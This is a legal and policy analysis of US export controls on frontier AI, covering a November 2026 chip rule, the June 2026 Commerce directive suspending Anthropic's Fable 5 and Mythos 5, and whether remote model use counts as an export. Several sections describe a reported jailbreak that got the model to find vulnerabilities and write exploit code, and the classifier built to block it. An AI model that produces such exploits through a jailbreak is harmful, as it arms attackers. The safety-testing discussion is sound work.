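The November rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. BIS therefore applied the new license requirement to the chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

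"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly the TPP of 760 H100s.

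That is small by the standards of AI training. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 760 of them would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which 4E091 applied. But the same chips could fine-tune an existing model or run one for many users, and BIS says it wants to prevent both training and running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work.

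Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centers that share resources and operate as a unified whole count as one. A center that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips may then need a license, because the change of use counts as a transfer. Exporters also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of US content. Even so, a customer could apparently rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centers.

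BIS will review applications case by case. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027 by Gayed's count, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because it does not see the same security threat in them.

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies based in the United States can receive chips there without a license if the exporter files reports, which Gayed says are monthly. The California developer can therefore equip its own data center in Brazil fairly easily. If it hosted its model with a Brazilian cloud company instead, that company's chip supplier would need a license.

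In the rule, BIS now mostly writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", citing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. According to a footnote, the new term simply replaces the old one. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore what BIS used to call an advanced AI chip, and "SI" does not indicate whether a model outperforms people.

BIS's summary of the rule contains no requirement to evaluate models. The new license requirements depend on the chips, the amount of computing power, the destination, and where the customer and its parent are based. The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the AI system is for, but does not require a test of its abilities.

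The remaining rules appear to restrict renting out chips more than exporting model weights. A data center in Japan may need a license for its chips if it wants to rent 800 H100s to an ordinary Chinese company, but an American developer could apparently send that company the weights of a frontier model without a license. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to do so, and BIS could still forbid it with an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, when 4E091 was still part of the regulations.

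## The June 2026 export directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export restrictions, and that night the company switched off its two newest models for every customer. This was the first time the government had used export law to cut off users' access to AI models, and Lutnick did not rely on 4E091. He withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and government researchers had tested them.

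### The order on voluntary testing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing that relied on cooperation. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the policy change to April. That month Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, which alarmed officials in Washington.

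The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a testing program. They had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Commerce, which contains BIS and CAISI, had only a consulting role.

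The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Government access could last up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. Many summaries instead count the 30 days back from the public release, which would normally come later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

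Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, with keeping licensing out of the order. Before the letter to Anthropic, Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute to support it, and that the order invoked none.

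Several critics later accused the administration of breaking this promise. But the disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section of the order as a source of licensing power. The order's general provisions leave agencies' existing legal authority intact, and Commerce already had a licensing power under ECRA. So the letter to Anthropic went against the spirit of the order without clearly violating its text.

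### The release on June 9

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

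The government had already had a chance to test Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior instead of a single narrow task.

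Accounts conflict about what the government thought of the release. Karen Freifeld of Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had approved it. But an administration official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause it. Both could be right if officials approved the release and then changed their minds when they heard about a jailbreak. Neither source is named, so it is hard to be sure.

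### The letter and the shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told the company to apply for an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement applied to every foreign destination and every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

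Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal authorities that Lutnick cited:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, a section of ECRA that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, a section of the EAR that lets BIS tell a person that certain exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in countries of concern.

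Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Freifeld reports that Lutnick warned of such a diversion to China, Russia or other countries of concern. Lawyers dispute whether these provisions support a worldwide control and whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export. One of Anthropic's customers soon sued.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

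A license requirement for foreigners thus cut off Americans' access to the model too. A control on copies of the weights, like the one BIS wrote in 2025, would probably have left most of the service running. Lutnick's letter had a much larger effect because it covered access. The next such letter might disrupt Americans less. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with such a directive.

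### The evidence about the jailbreak

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

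It is unclear how serious the bypass was. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, says a US company warned officials that it gave access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. On June 12, Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and previously known, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any problems. That statement did not mention exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on June 30.

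Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It reported that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the single exploit, it tested eight other models, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the Amazon technique gave a foreign intelligence service only what it could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer.

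Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and had a great deal of money at stake. The comparison also covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how much a skilled attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with the same technique, which a cautious official would want to know.

Most outside experts supported Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

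On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and requested answers by June 26 (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and which organizations had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. Other questions covered whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement. A written testing rule would have settled most of these points before anyone released a model.

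### The return of the models

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns. This is the closest thing to a standard for passing in the public accounts, and Anthropic had to find out in private meetings what would meet it.

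Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

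Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. It was going only to a small set of organizations that the government had approved, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Restricting who may use a model can partly substitute for restricting what it will do, especially if officials are worried that a foreign intelligence service will get the model.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. (Some secondary accounts wrongly put the restoration on June 18.)

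| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | None | None |
| June 26 | None | Organizations on Lutnick's list |
| July 1 | The public | A set of US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

### The new safeguard and the government's tests

The main technical change was a new classifier. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the Amazon technique gave access only to what the margin covers, not to seriously dangerous abilities.

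Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier works in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, an attacker may still get the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards intervene, and the classifier would then have made little practical difference. The classifier would have mattered more if the technique could get something from Fable 5 that weaker models could not provide, but Anthropic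 denies that it could.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The verdict includes no scores, and Anthropic had an incentive to publicize it. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why Commerce had to withdraw the model from everyone while Anthropic improved them.

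### Anthropic's commitments

Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had met him during the negotiations. According to Spencer Fane's summary of the letter, Anthropic committed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

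Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own:

- **Access before release.** If a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. They can then run their own capability evaluations and test the safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
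- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- **Joint research.** It will set up dedicated teams and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

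The first item is very close to what a testing requirement would involve. But Anthropic says the list combines new proposals with work it was already doing, and that it had collaborated with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years, so not everything on the list resulted from the letter.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same things. Commerce had no such agreed scale in June, so it could not cite a published severity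 level that Fable 5 had exceeded.

### How the license requirement worked as leverage

The government obtained a new safeguard, another round of tests, and promises of early access to future models without a written rule requiring any testing. It did this by making the models unavailable and negotiating the conditions for their return. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. Fortune notes that the company had recently filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation that had topped $900 billion.

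Lutnick got these results without attaching conditions to a license. His later letters narrowed the license requirement and then removed it, so Anthropic's promises don't appear to be license conditions, and breaking one would probably not be an export violation in itself. The government's main remedy would be to send another letter.

The June 30 letter gives Anthropic very little protection if the government wants to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and doesn't guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are also undisclosed. Another developer could conclude from the case that it should cooperate with the government, but it couldn't work out which test its model has to pass.

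The government's influence also seems to have outlasted the license requirement. Once Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give more Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, but it said that same day that it was still coordinating with the government to do so, both in the United States and abroad.

It is harder to say how much extra testing the letter produced. Anthropic already had a testing partnership with CAISI, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The letter seems to have added a repeat of those tests, a classifier aimed at one technique, and broader promises about future models. Those promises could prove the most valuable part if Anthropic keeps them, but it made them under pressure and the details aren't public.

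Testing may not have been the government's main purpose at first. On June 12 an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks. On this account, the shutdown gave the government time to strengthen its defenses and would have been useful even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

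### The government's defense and its critics

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the agency's budget. As S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and denied that it was based on a phone call.

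When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and said that an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, did not require one.

Kessler's testimony would fit the official's account to Axios if CAISI had assessed the Amazon finding before Lutnick sent the letter. The public can't check whether it did. Anthropic reported a favorable CAISI verdict on the safeguards, so if CAISI had reached a more alarming conclusion earlier in June, releasing that conclusion would help the government's case.

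Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but said the directive did not follow such a process. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would follow if the standard were that nobody may find any jailbreak at all and if, as Anthropic says, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. But the government never published its standard, so it is unclear whether it was that strict.

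At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases.

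Outside critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticized a closed process with criteria the public had never seen, and asked Congress to legislate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its greater concern was that a president could abuse this power, for example by giving early access to his own party's national committee and denying it to the other party's.

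Politics may have played a part in the Anthropic case. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. However, the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, even though OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Defense Department for classified work.

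### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. The company had planned an open release, but at the government's request it began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

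According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The delay therefore lasted about 12 days. Nothing indicates that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's, so the government seems to have obtained the delay just by asking.

The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since Anthropic's models had gone offline only two weeks earlier. But OpenAI described the preview as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and it might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

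Kessler made the connection more explicit at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had the authority to make the next frontier developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer doesn't follow the process set out in the June order, and that companies now know this. So the head of BIS was presenting export controls as the penalty for staying out of a voluntary testing program, which supports the critics' description better than anything in the order itself.

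### The framework after August

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents. Semafor expected it to mirror the evaluations of advanced models already under way. On August 4, White House staff went over the framework in meetings with companies, including Nvidia. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

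The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Trump had ordered the benchmarking process to be classified from the start. That may be justified, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker. But because the framework as a whole is secret, a company outside the process can't tell in advance whether the government would expect it to submit a model, or what would happen if the model did badly.

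Officials have continued to mention export controls as a sanction. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, said in an interview that the government would use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

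No similar letter to another model developer appears to have become public since June. This is only weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, because these letters are normally private. The letter to Anthropic became public because the company announced it while shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users. A letter about an unreleased model could easily stay secret.

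## When hosting or using a model counts as an export

Many lawyers doubt that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it, but the June 2026 letter to Anthropic rested on that assumption. With few exceptions, BIS can require a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer. If a developer's plans involve none of these, BIS has no license to withhold and so cannot insist on tests.

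### What the definitions cover

BIS's first definition of an export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. An item that leaves the country is therefore an export even if its owner stays the same and nobody looks at it.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export," even if nothing crosses the border. An inspection counts as a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code, so looking at an item without learning the technology behind it is not enough.

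If a Brazilian engineer reads controlled weights in London, BIS treats this as a reexport to Brazil, although it exempts some releases to vetted long-term staff. BIS also requires the same permission for handing over "access information", such as a password or decryption key, as for handing over the weights themselves, if the person doing so knows that it will lead to an unauthorized release.

### Six cases

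| Case | Is it an export of the weights? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A US company copies weights to its own data center in London | Yes | Nearly certain |
| A user in Paris sends a prompt to a model running in Virginia | Probably not | Fairly sure, but Commerce acted on the opposite view in June 2026 |
| A foreign engineer in San Francisco can read the weights | Yes, a deemed export, once the engineer opens or receives the file | Fairly sure |
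| A foreign employee in San Francisco only uses the chat interface | Probably not | Slightly surer than for Paris |
| A company stores an encrypted backup abroad | No, if it meets BIS's conditions | Nearly certain |
| A foreign cloud company hosts the weights and rents out their use | Yes when the weights arrive, probably not for each prompt | Nearly certain about the copy, less so about the customers |

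A "yes" in the table does not mean that the exporter needs a license, which it usually doesn't now that BIS has deleted 4E091.

**The London copy** is the case that is most clearly an export, because the file leaves the country. The law firm Hogan Lovells says a user in the United States also exports controlled data by saving it to a cloud server abroad. The exclusion for encrypted files probably doesn't change this, because a working copy has to be decrypted, and BIS requires permission for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person".

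That exclusion covers the encrypted backup. BIS says the ability to access a properly encrypted file is not a release, so the foreign company that owns the disks has not legally received the weights. That would change if the developer gave the company the key.

The case of **the engineer who can read the weights** is less certain for two reasons. One is that an engineer who has permission to open the file but never does so has probably not received an export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

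The other reason is the exclusion of object code, which the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as the file a compiler makes from a programmer's source code. Weights resemble object code in that computers use them directly and people can't easily read them, but they don't come from a compiler, and they contain most of what a rival would need to reproduce the model. BIS treated weights as technology in 2025, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". If that is right, giving the engineer a copy is a deemed export.

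With **the foreign cloud**, sending the weights to the host is an export for the same reason as the London copy. It is less clear whether the host makes another regulated transfer each time it takes on a customer. BIS's 2014 cloud opinion suggests it does not, because customers never receive the software. But a change of end use also counts as an in-country transfer, and in the November 2026 chip rule BIS applied this to chips in data centers that take on Chinese customers. BIS could try to do the same for weights if a host in Brazil began serving a different kind of customer.

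When a user in Paris prompts a model hosted in the United States, or a foreign employee in the United States only chats with one, the question is whether using a model reveals or transmits it. The argument for an export is slightly weaker for the employee, because nothing leaves the country and the government has to show that the model was released to the employee. With the Paris user, the government can at least point to an answer that crossed the border.

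### Why remote use is probably not an export

BIS has considered cloud services three times, in advisory opinions that answered companies' questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a provider of computing power that its service was not subject to the EAR, because it did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The EAR would apply if the provider sent the customer controlled software or unpublished instructions for using the service. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter that the company could not follow without knowing its customers' nationality.

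The 2009 opinion doesn't perfectly fit a hosted model. The provider had told BIS that it couldn't see which applications its customers ran, whereas an AI developer supplies the application and everything valuable in it. BIS also warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

BIS returned to the subject in January 2011, when it considered a cloud provider whose foreign IT administrators could see customers' controlled technology. According to Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), BIS reasoned that a provider is generally not the exporter of its customers' data and so makes no deemed export when its staff see it. Export Law Blog was unimpressed, judging in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that there was "no clear victor". Nixon Peabody found BIS's reasoning hard to square with the idea of a deemed export, and pointed out that it left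 the customer responsible.

The 2011 opinion gives AI developers little protection when their own foreign engineers read the weights, because the weights are not a customer's data. It might also hurt a developer that puts its model on someone else's cloud, because the developer is then the customer and may have to make sure that the provider's foreign staff can't read the weights.

The third opinion fits a hosted model best. A company asked about an online store whose users run programs in the cloud instead of downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software is exported, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. This held even when the users were foreign governments and the program was encryption software that they might have needed a license to download. DeButts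 (2014), a lawyer, thought the opinion completed the guidance on how companies could serve foreign customers without export permission.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner using a program such as Photoshop on a US server gets exactly the same use from it as from a downloaded copy. The objection is fair if the government is worried about what people do with the program. But a developer keeps control of a model it hosts and not of one that people download, so the distinction between use and possession matters more for AI models than for photo editors.

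In the 2014 opinion, BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", which is awkward for AI companies. BIS did not explain the sentence. It probably meant that the processed data sent back to a user could itself be controlled, for instance if the program produced an engineering design. It is unlikely to have meant that using a program reveals the technology inside it, because that would contradict most of the opinion.

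*Harvard Law Review* draws an analogy to object code. BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. If the chance of laborious extraction doesn't make showing object code a release, the chance of extracting a model's abilities from its answers shouldn't make those answers one either. The analogy is stronger for a foreign user in San Francisco than for one in Paris, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, though the Paris user doesn't receive the model in any form.

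The June letter's wording may also have been too narrow for its purpose. *Harvard Law Review* reports that it covered "sending or taking" the models abroad and "release of the model" to a foreign national. If a chat reveals no technology, neither phrase clearly covers ordinary users. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in its June 23 lawsuit. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had little reason to test a narrow reading on the night the letter arrived.

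A 2024 rule on software keys might give Commerce some support for treating access to a hosted model as an export. BIS controls a software key in the same way as the program it unlocks, and an account credential similarly lets someone use a hosted model. But permission to export a program also covers its key, which suggests that BIS had in mind programs that the customer receives.

Export law can apply to remote use even if that use is not an export. BIS noted in 2009 that the catch-all controls on knowingly assisting weapons work also apply to services. If an AI company learned that a user in Paris was building a biological weapon, it would therefore need a license to keep helping, wherever it ran the model.

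### Could answers be used to copy the model?

The government's best policy argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* predicts that Commerce will argue that this risk makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic has helped make the argument plausible by repeatedly warning that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way.

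Distillation trains another model, perhaps with a different architecture, to imitate the original's behavior. This can transfer much of what makes the original valuable, but it doesn't transfer the weights. An ordinary conversation, such as a request for help with a spreadsheet, transfers almost nothing. A rule that treated every conversation as a release would cover hundreds of millions of people to catch a few very heavy users, whom the developer could limit or ban directly.

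When BIS wrote the January 2025 control, it already knew that developers train models on other models' text, but it did not restrict API use. It evidently did not think then that accessing a model was the same as possessing it.

Lawmakers have also treated distillation as a separate problem. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal for NIST, the federal standards agency, to help companies counter foreign distillation campaigns. The danger of distillation is a decent reason to give BIS new powers, but a weak reason to think that "release" already includes chatting with a model.

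### Could the answers themselves be controlled?

Rozenshtein raises a theory that is more promising for the government. If a model writes instructions for using controlled cyberattack software, the instructions may meet the EAR's definition of technology. Sending them to Paris would then be an export, even if the model stays in Virginia, and showing them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would be a deemed export. The government would not have to show that the instructions reveal anything about the model.

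Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* defends this view in detail, describing tests the Law Reform Institute ran on models from four leading US developers. The testers worked with an expert on the State Department's arms export rules and asked straightforward questions about several categories of defense equipment, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category.

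These results show that the theory matters in practice, but they do not establish how often models produce controlled information. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate. They also used the State Department's rules, which are separate from the EAR, so the results are only indirect evidence about what BIS could control.

Much of what a model writes is already public, and published information is generally outside the EAR. *Just Security* replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something new, and that sending an answer to one person is not publishing it. Both points seem right. But most new answers would still need no license for most destinations, because they are unrelated to any item on the control list. For example, a new soup recipe sent to a user in France is not export-controlled technology.

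It is also unclear who would be responsible for the export. *Just Security* argues that it should be the developer, which decides who gets access and what safeguards to use, and notes that civil liability can apply even if a user tricks the model. In 2009, however, BIS said that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a foreign user exports data produced by a computation. The user gets the main benefit but can't be the exporter either, because BIS's definition requires the exporter to be in the United States. Applying these rules literally to AI could leave a controlled answer with no exporter. *Just Security*'s view fits models better, because the customer contributes a prompt and the developer's system supplies the technical content.

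Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't easily justify the June letter. As *Harvard Law Review* points out, Commerce restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. It also acted before the answers existed, which looks like controlling potential access. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Evaluations would then be central evidence, because they are the best way to test that claim.

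The theory would give developers a strong reason to run such evaluations anyway, since a company that doesn't know what its model can produce can't know whether it is breaking the law. Testing would not be enough, because whether a license is needed also depends on who receives the answer, and users can lie about where they are. For foreign staff using unreleased models, which may have fewer safeguards, *Just Security* recommends the technology control plans that universities and defense companies already use, with screening, logs and regular audits.

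### The bill that would settle the question

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may regulate under ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

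This would cover the Paris user if weights count as the item and prompting a model counts as access to them, which seems likely. It would probably cover the employee in San Francisco too, because the definition depends on the distance between the person and the item and doesn't require a national border between them. The bill gives Commerce the power to control remote access, so nothing would change for foreign users until BIS used that power. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) overstates this by describing the bill as prohibiting remote access to controlled items without a license.

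The bill doesn't mention evaluations, but the Secretary could hardly judge the risk of using a model without some evidence of what it can do, and tests could provide that evidence. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk behind any planned rule and the rule's likely economic effects, though it would not need their approval.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in August. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported a move in July to add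 three export measures to the annual defense bill. These appear to have been the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, not the remote access bill.

Rozenshtein sees the House vote as a sign that current law does not cover foreign use of American software over a network. The vote is reasonable evidence of what lawmakers believed, but it shouldn't carry too much weight. Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts are usually wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law. The three cloud opinions are better evidence because they show how BIS understood its rules.

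### Why hosting abroad is a firmer basis for a license

Copying weights to a foreign data center is plainly an export, so BIS can control it without stretching the meaning of "release", waiting for the Senate to act or identifying dangerous answers one at a time. If BIS wants to make permission depend on evaluations, it is therefore much safer to start with foreign hosting than with foreign use. Rozenshtein also calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, but notes that controlling them would not affect ordinary users of a model that stays on American servers. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might be needed to fix the model.

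The November 2026 chip rule shows how BIS can regulate remote use of an item by controlling a transaction that is clearly an export. BIS applied an end-use control to the chips, which is a license requirement that depends on what the exporter knows about an item's future use. The control limits what computing power Chinese customers can rent, even though they will never receive the chips and BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export.

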